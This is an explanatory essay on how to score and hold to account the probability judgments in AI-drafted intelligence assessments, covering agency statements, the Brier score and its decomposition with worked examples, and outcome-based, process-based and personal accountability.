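# Auditing the probabilities in AI-written intelligence assessments

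## What AI now writes for intelligence agencies, and how a probability is scored

In an intelligence assessment, analysts use incomplete information to tell a government or military commander what they believe is happening or will happen. The main conclusions, called key judgments, appear at the top. A typical key judgment makes a claim and gives its likelihood, as in "Country X will probably not attack its neighbour in the next six months." Until recently people wrote all of these judgments, but agencies have begun to use AI models to draft assessments. An assessment counts as AI-drafted if a model produced any of its text or probabilities, even if a person approved the result.

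Some of the likelihoods in AI-written assessments will be wrong, though "wrong" needs a careful definition here. Anyone who wants to check them needs to know which parts of an assessment the AI wrote and what it means to score a probability against events.

### Assessments and their readers

In *AI and expertise*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin (a pen name) describes intelligence as a delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meeting, so they delegate collecting and interpreting information to a service that can recruit a source there or photograph a missile site. An assessment contains the interpretation. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) divides this work into detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, choosing between rival interpretations, assessing confidence, bringing dissent into the open and building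 consensus.

The readers are few and senior. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes the country's national assessments, and a committee of senior officials from across government reviews and endorses them for ministers. In Canberra, according to The Strategist's *AI is revolutionising journalism. Intelligence is next*, the most senior readers face a "blizzard" of single-source reports and finished assessments, typically still on paper. A single-source report passes on what one agent, intercept or image supplied, while a finished assessment weighs many such reports, comes to a view and contains the key judgments.

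### What the agencies have said about AI drafting

The most specific public statement comes from Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, who spoke in Washington on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said AI "coworkers" in the analysts' software would "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards, its rules for sound analysis. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Ellis wants the coworkers in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

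Accounts differ on how much of that first report the AI wrote, which matters to an auditor. Defense One says only that the CIA used AI to generate it. Semafor described it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it "fully autonomous". These accounts all describe the same disclosure, so their agreement adds little. "Report" is also a broad term that covers both a machine summary of foreign broadcasts and a judgment on whether a government will fall. The April remarks establish that the CIA has produced at least one AI-generated report and plans to use AI in drafting key judgments, but not that a finished assessment with machine-chosen probabilities has reached a president.

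Later statements have added more ambition than detail. In June, CIA director John Ratcliffe promised that the agency would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct". In the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he also says that only people can decide which path to follow, but he doesn't mention how anyone checks an AI draft. According to an opinion article from the same month, The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, Ellis says that analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. The article also lists practical questions this raises, including one that nobody at the CIA has publicly answered, which is what level of confidence should accompany a machine-generated insight.

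The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US military and government, has gone further in public. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a standard label for products that no person had touched: "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine only handled the product's dissemination or also interpreted the image, and that software fills in the matrix from the details of each product. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. The agency did not release the template or its full wording.

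Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, promised a new AI framework in May 2026 and called it the blueprint for an "AI first organization". Bredenkamp said in the same speech that AI "does not replace human judgment" and that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). That wording leaves open whether people would stay in the loop on less important decisions.

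Public statements from allied countries are older and more cautious. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS, 2024) found that the six agencies it oversees were at different stages of adopting AI and mostly used it to make sense of large, unstructured datasets. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), which studied how to present "AI-enriched intelligence" to decision-makers so that the analysis stays rigorous and transparent. Their decision to commission it suggests they expected AI-derived material to reach ministers. Both documents date from 2024, and practice may have changed a good deal since.

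### Three degrees of AI authorship

These statements do not distinguish between an AI model sorting material for a human author, writing a draft that a person then edits, and writing alone. For an audit, the important difference is whether the model or a person chose the probability.

Sorting is by far the best-documented use. NGA's deputy director told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that automated tools for spotting changes, features and patterns now do about 30 percent of basic analytic work (Markham 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). The deputy director also said that NGA Maven, the agency's platform for detecting objects in imagery, had over 30,000 active users and in some cases cut the time to find an object of interest by as much as 80 percent. According to The Cipher Brief, the National Security Agency uses software to identify speakers and translate over 90 languages,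 so that its analysts can hear the small relevant part of millions of intercepts. In all these uses, a human still picks the likelihood. The software's mistakes still affect it, mostly through omissions, because an analyst cannot weigh an image that the software never brought up. A score computed on the analyst's forecasts will not separate the software's errors from the analyst's.

Ellis described the CIA's AI coworkers as drafting text for a human to edit, but also said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". These statements are hard to reconcile, because a key judgment is only a sentence or two long and contains little more than a claim and a word such as "likely". If the AI drafts it, the AI has already proposed an answer, and the analyst only decides whether to change it. Analysts may change these drafts often, but no agency has published figures, and an agency could produce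 them only if it kept the AI's first draft alongside the version it sent out.

The public evidence of AI writing without a human consists of NGA's labelled products and, if Semafor's description is right, the CIA's first report. The NGA products come from imagery, which more readily supports a description, such as the number of aircraft on an airfield, than a forecast of what those aircraft will do. Whitworth spoke of no human hands being involved, but he also said that a person may need to double-check the model for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

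NGA's matrix instead divides the field by the step the machine performed. The essay *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (June 2026) separates "AI-facilitated" outputs, which an analyst could in principle have produced by hand, from "AI-generated" ones, which draw on patterns no analyst would have found, and argues that the latter need much harder scrutiny. This division is sensible for training people but less useful for assigning responsibility, because a language model that writes "we judge it likely" is doing something any analyst could do, and the division doesn't settle who chose "likely".

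### What a stated probability claims

Assessments usually express likelihood in words such as "likely" or "almost certain", and agencies publish official scales that tie those words to ranges of numbers. Suppose for now that "likely" in some document means 80%. Scoring that 80% still requires two distinctions.

Probability is how likely an event is, whereas analytic confidence is a rating, usually low, moderate or high, of how sound the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. People often confuse the two because "I'm fairly confident it will happen" can express either in ordinary speech. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can give a 50% probability of heads on the next toss with high confidence. Someone asked whether an unfamiliar general will support a coup might also say 50%, but with very low confidence because they have no evidence. One new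 informant could move the coup estimate to 90%, while the coin estimate would stay at 50%.

Scoring rules use the probability but not the confidence rating. An agency could check confidence separately, for instance by testing whether its high-confidence judgments change less as new evidence comes in.

The other distinction is between a forecast and a judgment about a present but hidden fact. "The ceasefire will hold until 1 March" is a forecast. "The factory is making centrifuge parts" is already true or false, but the analyst cannot see which. Both can carry a probability, and an analyst may be equally unsure of each, but they differ in how the answer becomes known. To resolve a forecast is to settle, by a rule fixed in advance, whether the event happened. Anyone can do this for the ceasefire on 2 March, provided that someone wrote down beforehand what counts as holding. What the factory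 is making may stay hidden for decades. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes a false AI-assisted report about a hidden fact of this kind, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

Some judgments in intelligence reports explain events without predicting anything. When Mandel and Barnes (2014) reviewed about six years of reports from one strategic intelligence unit for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, they therefore had to code whether each judgment was a forecast. One forecast they reproduce gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. Everything that follows relies on statements like this one, which give a probability, an event and a deadline.

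### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that will happen than to events that will not. A forecaster can have either without the other, and the most common measure of forecast accuracy combines them.

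That measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

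In a hypothetical set of twenty forecasts, the forecaster called ten events 80% likely, and seven of them happened. The forecaster called the other ten 20% likely, and one of them happened.

In the 80% group, each event that happened adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each that did not adds 0.8² = 0.64. Seven happened and three did not, so the group's total is 0.28 + 1.92 = 2.20. In the 20% group, the one event that happened adds 0.64 and the other nine add 0.04 each, for a total of 1.00. The two groups add up to 3.20, and dividing by the twenty forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.16.

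By itself 0.16 is not very informative. It could come from a sharp forecaster on hard questions or a dull one on easy questions. So Mandel and Barnes, following standard practice, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

Outcome variance depends only on the base rate, the share of events of a given kind that happen, so the forecaster cannot affect it. If the base rate is b, the variance is b(1 − b). Here 8 of the 20 events happened, so b is 0.4 and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The variance is largest when half of the events happen and shrinks as the base rate approaches 0 or 1.

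The discrimination term uses the squared difference between the base rate and how often events happened in each group of forecasts with the same stated probability. Events in the 80% group happened 70% of the time, which is 0.3 above the base rate, and events in the 20% group happened 10% of the time, which is 0.3 below it. Both squares are 0.09, so their average is 0.09. This term is subtracted because it counts in the forecaster's favour.

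Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the same group frequencies. Events the forecaster put at 80% happened 70% of the time, and events put at 20% happened 10% of the time. Both gaps are 0.1, which is 0.01 when squared, so the average squared gap, the calibration error, is 0.01.

Put together: 0.16 = 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.01.

The algebra for one group shows why the three parts add up exactly. If the forecaster gives each event in the group a probability f and the events happen with frequency g, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome is (f − g)² + g(1 − g). The first term is the group's calibration error. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which is 0.21 for the events called 80% likely and 0.09 for those called 20% likely, with an average of 0.15. That average equals the original variance of 0.24 minus the 0.09 that the forecaster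 removed by sorting the events into groups.

The three parts add up exactly only if every forecast in a group gives the same probability. The unit that Mandel and Barnes studied used a fixed scale, so its forecasts fell into nine categories. But a language model may write 73% in one draft and 78% in the next, so an auditor has to group nearby values into bins. The three parts then add up only approximately, and the result depends slightly on where the bins begin and end.

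### Perfectly calibrated and useless

Suppose a second forecaster gives each of the same twenty events a 40% probability. Exactly 40% of them happen, so the calibration error is zero, lower than the first forecaster's. Discrimination is also zero, because all the forecasts fall into one group whose frequency equals the base rate. The forecasts therefore can't help a commander decide which of the twenty events to prepare for. The score is 0.24 − 0 + 0 = 0.24.

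The table sets several forecasters against the same events.

| What the forecaster says | Variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for ten events, 20% for ten | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 70% and 10% for the same two groups | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 40% for everything | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 50% for everything | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 100% for the eight that happen, 0% for the rest | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

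The row with 70% and 10% shows the first forecaster after recalibration, which means adjusting the stated probabilities by a formula fitted to past errors. Here the formula subtracts ten percentage points from each. The score improves from 0.16 to 0.15, and recalibration cannot improve it further because it does not change how the forecaster sorted the events. Poor calibration is often easy to fix, but poor discrimination usually means that the forecaster, human or machine, lacks information or does not know how to interpret it.

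The first forecaster's probabilities were ten points too high in both groups, but squaring the errors hides their direction. The forecaster tends to overestimate the chance that things will happen, which is different from overconfidence, where probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%. Mandel and Barnes used a signed index to detect overconfidence, and on these twenty forecasts it comes to exactly zero, because the 80% forecasts were too close to 100% by the same amount that the 20% forecasts were too far from 0%. In a warning office this tendency would mean too many alarms, and an auditor who looked only at the Brier score, or only at the signed index, would miss it.

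The variance term depends on how often the events happen, so raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Imagine a set of questions about coups, in which 5% of the events happen. A model that answers 5% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95, a little under 0.05. That looks much better than the 0.16 above, at less than a third of it, but the model's forecasts do nothing to separate the coups that happen from those that don't. A Brier score quoted by a vendor or an agency therefore means little without the base rate. Mandel and Barnes deal with this by dividing discrimination by variance, which gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. That share is 0.09 / 0.24, or about 38%, for the first forecaster and zero for the coup model.

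The gap is squared because the simpler measure, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, rewards exaggeration. Suppose an analyst believes that an event has an 80% chance. Under the plain distance, the expected penalty is 0.32 for stating 80% and only 0.20 for stating 100%, so the analyst does better by exaggerating. With squares, the expected penalty is 0.16 for stating 80% and 0.20 for stating 100%. More generally, if the real chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected squared penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". The property matters for people whose careers depend on the score, and at least as much for a model that a developer trains against the score.

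### Why one miss does not refute a probability

If an AI-drafted assessment gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will hold until March, and the ceasefire collapses in February, the forecast receives a heavy penalty of 0.64. The collapse doesn't prove the assessment wrong, because a single outcome can refute only a probability of 0% or 100%. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about one in five should fail to happen. Twenty such forecasts should therefore include about four failures, and a record with none would suggest that the forecaster was too timid.

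A single outcome is still some evidence. The collapse had a 20% chance of happening if the model's "80%" is sound, and a 40% chance if things it calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time. It therefore doubles the odds that the model is overconfident in this way rather than sound. Someone who began with good reasons to trust the model should trust it only somewhat less.

Even ten forecasts provide only weak evidence about calibration. In the worked example, seven of the ten events called 80% likely happened. If each event truly had an 80% chance, independently of the others, seven or fewer would happen about 32% of the time, so the shortfall may be luck rather than a calibration error. If only seventy of a hundred such events happened, the evidence of miscalibration would be strong, because luck would produce a count that low only about 1% of the time. These figures assume that the events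 are independent. Ten forecasts that all depend on whether one war breaks out are closer to a single forecast than to ten.

An auditor can therefore score only a track record, and has to know whose record it is. This is simple for a human analyst, but for an AI-drafted assessment it depends on who chose the number. If a model wrote 60% and the analyst changed it to 80% before publication, the published figure counts toward their joint record. The auditor would need a saved copy of the draft to work out how the model would have done by itself.

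## Three views of how an AI-written assessment should answer for its errors

A saved first draft shows who chose a probability, but not what should happen when the forecast goes badly. In the earlier example, an AI-drafted assessment gave a ceasefire an 80% chance of holding until March. If the ceasefire collapsed in February, a statistician would ask how the model's other 80% forecasts turned out. A veteran analyst would want to see the sources and the argument, and a minister would probably ask who approved the assessment.

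These questions reflect different views of accountability. Outcome accountability means judging forecasters by whether their forecasts came true, and process accountability means judging them by how they reached those forecasts. The minister's question comes from an older government practice, in which a named official answers for an office's work whatever went wrong inside it. Most people hold more than one of these views but disagree about which should prevail when, for example, a model has a good record but nobody can explain its latest judgment.

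### Score the outcomes

Suppose a commander will withdraw peacekeepers unless the ceasefire has at least a 70% chance of holding. The assessment puts the chance at 80%, so the peacekeepers stay. But if events that the model calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time, the commander should have withdrawn the peacekeepers under that rule. The commander couldn't tell this from the assessment, because a language model can write just as confidently even when it knows little about the country. The error would show up only in a record of the model's earlier forecasts and their outcomes.

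Some officials object that world politics is too uncertain for numbers. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, replies in *War and Chance* (2019) that leaders who decide whether to risk a war are already acting on some view of the probabilities, even when vague language hides it.

Agencies have usually preferred to learn by reviewing their work critically. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman argue in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that agencies learn false lessons from such reviews. They point to other complex fields, where experts who relied only on critical reviews often drew conclusions that measurement showed to be wrong. The three wrote for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and found that many people in the intelligence agencies resisted measurement.

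In a hypothetical case, an agency issues 100 judgments at 80% probability, and 20 of them fail, as expected. Analysts had set aside a report that pointed the other way in 60% of the cases, and the share was the same among failures and successes. A board that reviews only the 20 failures will find a discarded report in about 12 of them and may conclude that discarding contrary reports causes failures. But analysts also discarded such a report in about 48 of the 80 successes, so the board's conclusion is false. If the agency acts on it, analysts will start giving weight to stray reports that they were right to ignore.

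Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who led a winning team in a US government forecasting tournament, described a larger version of this problem in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011). Critics blamed the agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for failing to connect scattered clues, and after the invasion of Iraq for inferring weapons programmes that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers called this "accountability ping-pong". An agency can always miss fewer attacks by warning more readily, but it will also raise more false alarms. Only better discrimination reduces both kinds of error, and an agency that doesn't score its forecasts can't tell whether a reform improved its discrimination or only made it warn more readily.

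AI models strengthen the case for scoring in some ways. Analysts often dislike giving numbers, but a developer can make a model attach a probability to every judgment it writes. A model can also answer a thousand questions overnight, which gives the auditor enough forecasts to measure calibration once the outcomes are known. The auditor can then rerun the model on the original evidence with one report removed and see whether the probability changes. An analyst who has learned the outcome can't repeat the judgment as if they hadn't, although a newer model whose training data covers the outcome has the same difficulty.

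Holding an assessment to account for its errors depends on an honest record of its judgments. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners who build commercial intelligence programs, proposes storing each judgment as the analyst made it, with the weight given to each source, and never revising it. It also proposes scoring the judgments with methods such as the Brier score and tracing a bad one to the weighting that caused it. The practitioners concede that this doesn't in itself make anyone more accurate and that they have no long track record yet. But they are wrong to claim that accuracy can now become measurable "for the first time in history." Mandel and Barnes scored years of ordinary intelligence reports in 2014, and Lehner and colleagues scored ten open-source products, both without AI-native records.

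A harder problem for scoring is that a track record covers one model working with particular sources and instructions, and developers replace their models often. By the time a year-long forecast about a government's survival resolves, the agency may have retired the model that made it. Someone will then have to decide how much of the old record applies to the new model.

### Review the reasoning

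Scores also come too late to help the minister. In the week the ceasefire collapses, the minister wants to know whether the assessment was reasonable, but a single bad result is weak evidence about the model. Someone can answer the minister's question by looking at what the assessment said and what it was based on.

Such reviews are based on the principle that a good judgment can turn out badly. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, quotes Michael Hayden, who ran both the National Security Agency and the CIA: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." Analysts work with partial, unreliable and often contradictory information, so careful analysts will sometimes reach the wrong conclusion and careless ones the right one. An agency that promotes whoever was right last year will therefore promote some people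 who were only lucky.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) quotes a long passage in which he attributes the worst mistakes in the best-known cases mostly to the decision-makers who read the intelligence, and only occasionally to the analysts who wrote it. Robert Jervis, also a political scientist, studied the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons and concluded that better analysis of the same evidence would have made the judgment less certain but would probably not have reversed it. If Betts and Jervis are right, scoring analysts by outcomes can penalise them for errors that no available method would have prevented.

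Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, applied the same argument to a single estimate when he defended a famous mistake. The agencies judged, in an estimate of 19 September 1962 on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to station nuclear missiles there that could strike the United States. Soviet ships had already begun to unload such missiles, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October.

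In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Kent argued that the analysts had reasoned properly from the evidence they had. Putting missiles in Cuba would have broken with Soviet practice as they knew it, and it carried an obvious risk of war. Refugees had reported missiles there, but they had been making such reports since long before any arrived. Kent thought the analysts had correctly worked out what a sensible Soviet leader would do, and that Nikita Khrushchev then misjudged how the Americans would react. To Kent, the Soviet retreat in October seemed to confirm the analysts' view of the risk. On this account, no method can reliably predict when an opponent is about to make a serious mistake.

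Kent's defence is persuasive, but any office could offer a similar one after any wrong estimate. It also leaves out that people could reason differently from the same evidence. John McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected that missiles were coming because he thought the Soviet air-defence batteries photographed by Americans in August must have been there to protect something. But one case in which he was right and the analysts were wrong doesn't prove that his reasoning was better than theirs.

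People who favour scoring would answer that only other cases can settle this. The estimate gave no number, but suppose that Kent's office meant 10%, and that it issued ten independent judgments at 10%. If the office's probabilities were accurate, at least one of the ten unlikely events would happen about 65% of the time, so one miss like Cuba would not show that its judgment was poor. Three or more would happen only about 7% of the time, so an office with three such misses would have trouble explaining them all by other people's foolish decisions.

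Kent relied on one reader's honest reconstruction of what the analysts had thought. After the Iraq estimate, the United States tried to make such reviews systematic. A 2004 law required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, to make someone responsible for checking the quality of finished intelligence. The rules that followed, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine tradecraft standards. The table summarizes each standard and gives a check that a reviewer could make on an AI draft.

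| Tradecraft standard | A possible check on an AI draft |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Does the draft disclose weak sources and the model's own part in the work? |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Does it give a likelihood and the reasons for it? |
| Separate underlying information from assumptions and judgments | Can the reader tell which sentences come from a source and which are inference? |
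| Analyse alternatives | Is the rival explanation plausible, and does the draft explain why it is weaker? |
| Show relevance to the customer and address implications | Does it answer the question this reader has to decide? |
| Argue clearly and logically | Does the conclusion follow from the evidence cited? |
| Explain changes in judgment, or their consistency | If the probability has moved, did new evidence move it or a new version of the model? |
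| Make accurate judgments | What happened? |
| Use effective visual information where appropriate | Do the charts and maps match the data? |

These are still the nine standards. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates them to 2007 and records that the director revised and approved them in January 2015 and reapproved them in June 2023. ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, the 2015 text, applies them to evaluating assessments as well as producing them. An ODNI technical amendment added a requirement that agency heads train analysts in them every year. Some outside collections are out of date. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, lists only the 2015 version.

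One of the nine standards, accuracy, depends on outcomes, so a reviewer can't check it by reading the draft. A review against the other eight holds analysts and managers accountable for how the document reads. This weakens the claim by Robert Cardillo, a former ODNI official whom Marcoci and colleagues quote, that the directive holds them "accountable for results".

Some critics argue that the standards are common sense and that good analysts were following them long before 2004. Others believe that analysis is a matter of insight, which no checklist can capture. Betts also offers limited support for the standards, because he thought that perfecting analytic procedures could improve intelligence only marginally, and that believing otherwise was dangerous if it made people overconfident.

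Marcoci and colleagues took a more testable approach by identifying three assumptions behind the directive: that different reviewers apply the standards consistently, that high ratings go with good reasoning, and that good reasoning goes with accurate judgment. They tested the first two in two experiments, using reports on invented problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. Reviewers showed at least "fair" agreement in the statistical sense, and even novices' ratings correlated at least moderately with those of experts. Basic training improved both results. But the findings changed considerably with the formula used to combine the nine ratings into one, and the choice of formula had received almost no attention.

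The experiments support the use of trained reviewers, at least on tidy problems. They did not test whether assessments with better reasoning come true more often, or at least carry better probabilities, which is the assumption that matters most for a commander. If that assumption is wrong, an agency could raise its tradecraft ratings every year without giving its readers a better idea of what will happen.

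#### Reviewing a model's reasoning

The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would do some of this reviewing, which would make it practical to review every draft. But if the same model writes and reviews a draft, the review may miss a mistaken assumption about a country's politics because both rely on it. An agency could test its AI reviewer the way Marcoci and colleagues tested people, by comparing its ratings with those of experts.

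*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what a human reviewer would need. McMahon, a senior US government analyst who wrote the report at Harvard, examined the standards on separating information from judgment and on analyzing alternatives. An AI tool would have to cite its source documents so that an analyst could check each claim and recreate the finding. It would also have to mark which words came directly from a source, keep its assumptions consistent, and change its conclusions when new information undermined them.

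McMahon's example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The watchers saw the suspect run red lights, drive the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. A summary that says only that the suspect drove "evasively" replaces those facts with an interpretation. An acceptable draft would list what the watchers saw, then say that such driving may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, and cite a source for that inference. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its finding.

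Checking citations like these would catch invented sources and exaggerated paraphrases, which are serious faults, but it would help less with the probability. A draft can cite three genuine reports accurately and still state 80% when the reports better support 60%.

The practitioners in The Cipher Brief want a complete record of reasoning, but only from human analysts. They accept that models can produce fluent reasoning, but argue that a model's account of its own reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached its conclusion. People's accounts of their own reasoning have the same weakness to some degree, but an auditor can test a model's account by experiment. If the draft says that three intercepted messages led to its 80% probability, the auditor can remove them and run the model again. If the probability stays at 80%, that suggests the messages had little effect on the estimate,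 though the model may have had other evidence that supported the same conclusion.

Another kind of process review looks at how a developer built the model. Under Whitworth, NGA, the imagery agency, launched a pilot program to accredit AI models. According to Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, Whitworth described accreditation as an evaluation of a program's methodology and the robustness of its "model development and test procedures". Accreditation makes sense for software that detects aircraft in images, because testers can count the aircraft and measure how often the software is right. A reader would learn much less from accreditation about whether a language model's judgment on a coup is sound, because the developer may have followed excellent procedures but tested the model on different kinds of questions.

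### Keep a named person responsible

People who hold the third view think a parliament is entitled to have a person explain why the government believed what it did. Neither a score nor a review gives the minister anyone to summon. If the ceasefire has collapsed and peacekeepers have died, parliament will want that explanation from a person even if the auditor reports that the model is well calibrated and the draft met all nine standards.

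Their case rests on the delegation that Martin described in the September 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*. When an intelligence officer hands part of the interpretation to a model, the decision-maker has not agreed to a new delegate and may not know about it. The officer is still accountable to the decision-maker.

AI researchers have started to treat delegation in similar terms. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents and to people in which delegation includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Holders of the third view would accept the transfer of tasks and perhaps of some authority, but would say that accountability has to stop at the last human in the chain, because a model can't be made to answer for its errors. An agency can question a model, but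 it gets newly generated text, with the problems just described. It can't reprimand the model or end its career. It can withdraw the model, but that prospect doesn't give the model a reason to check its next draft more carefully, as the prospect of facing a committee might for an analyst.

Someone who prefers scoring can reasonably reply that developers can train a model on its errors, and that this may change its behaviour more than a reprimand changes an analyst's. But training can improve only future forecasts. It doesn't explain to the public why the government relied on the one that was wrong, or who decided the model was good enough to use.

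Some writers argue for human responsibility on the grounds of what AI can't do. Pfaff asserts that "AI cannot think", and cites the output of a language model asked whether it can reason, which states that it generates patterns and not new knowledge. This is poor evidence, since a model's description of itself reflects how its developer trained it. The argument also makes responsibility depend on a technical question whose answer may change. Even if a model reasoned better than any of the agency's analysts, an agency might still want a person to answer for an assessment, just as a minister answers for the work of officials who know more than the minister.

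Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, gives the case a stronger basis. Filler writes about commanders who use AI weapons, but the structure of the argument also applies to analysts. Filler argues that a machine's lack of responsibility isn't the problem, because the law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee what their weapons will do and doesn't require the weapons to have intentions. An audit trail therefore provides the evidence for holding commanders to account and doesn't excuse them.

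In intelligence, this means that an analyst who signs an AI draft must have had good reason to expect the model to be reliable on that kind of question. That reason could come from a scored record or from tests of the model; without either, the analyst is guessing. So this version of personal responsibility depends on the evidence that would be collected under the other two views.

#### What the rules require

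American rules give the third view limited support. Directive 203 is written throughout as if an analyst does the analysis, and McMahon points out that it doesn't explicitly address technology. The closest provisions are the duty to describe methods, which could cover a note on the use of AI, and the duty to be alert to bias. McMahon doubts that such a note would be reliable, because analysts may not know when an upstream tool used AI to produce the findings they are working from.

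In June 2024, a year after the latest approval that ODNI lists, McMahon proposed adding language on generative AI to the directive. Analysts would have to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The proposal would make analysts answer for their explanations but would not require anyone to check whether their AI-assisted probabilities were any good.

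The agencies' AI ethics principles, which ODNI published in 2020, commit them to identifying who is responsible for the use of AI and for its results, but don't require a name on each assessment. The Biden White House went further in October 2024 with a framework on AI in national security, issued alongside a presidential memorandum. The framework forbade agencies to issue intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that made this clear to readers. This is a labelling rule, much like NGA's, so an agency could comply with it and still publish an assessment that nobody had approved.

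The framework's legal position has since become less secure. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for the memorandum, and ordered a review of actions agencies had taken under that order. Anyone relying on the 2024 rule would first have to confirm that it is still in force. The White House's April 2025 memorandum on AI in federal agencies doesn't replace it, because it excludes AI in national security systems. Directive 203 has the clearest standing of these rules, but it doesn't explicitly require a person to answer for what an AI model wrote.

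#### Whether a signature is enough

A rule requiring a signature would still face a practical objection. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, a Perry World House piece on military AI, argues that putting a human in front of a machine doesn't by itself reduce the risk and can create a false sense of security. The added load on people already under stress can even make accidents more likely. McMahon also cites studies of office workers in which some did better work with AI tools, but others relied on them too heavily, fell "asleep at the wheel" and let the tool's judgment replace their own.

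Time pressure would make this worse. An analyst with eight hours to approve forty drafts has twelve minutes for each, which is enough to fix the wording but hardly enough to rethink the probability. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, published in the same September issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, Edmondson warns that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, adds that the effects rarely show up as immediate errors, so neither the analyst nor a manager would get an early warning.

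The pressure to go faster is unlikely to ease. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a third article from that issue, former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier calls for new investment and policy changes to transform the craft, and warns that the intelligence agencies may otherwise become obsolete. Another former insider argues in The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* that others may optimise for speed and scale, but intelligence agencies have to offer rigor. An agency that wants both speed and rigor will need to decide how many drafts one person can honestly sign.

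The third view also needs to specify who is responsible for an error. Suppose a model overestimates the chance of coups by fifteen percentage points, and forty analysts each approve one of its drafts. Each analyst may have acted reasonably, since nobody could see the pattern from a single draft. The official who chose the model, or who should have been monitoring it, had a better chance of finding the error than any of the analysts. Holding only the signatories responsible would punish the people with the least information, so a fair version of the third view needs to name at least two people, one responsible for the assessment and one for the model.

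### The questions of fact behind the disagreement

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much a public is owed an explanation from a human being. Much of it, though, depends on facts that evidence could settle:

- Do enough key judgments resolve, and soon enough, to give a model a meaningful record while an agency is still using it?
- When a model writes "likely", do the analyst who approves the draft and the minister who reads it understand the same probability?
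- On the kinds of question that intelligence agencies face, are AI forecasts as well calibrated as those of good human forecasters, and do they discriminate as well?
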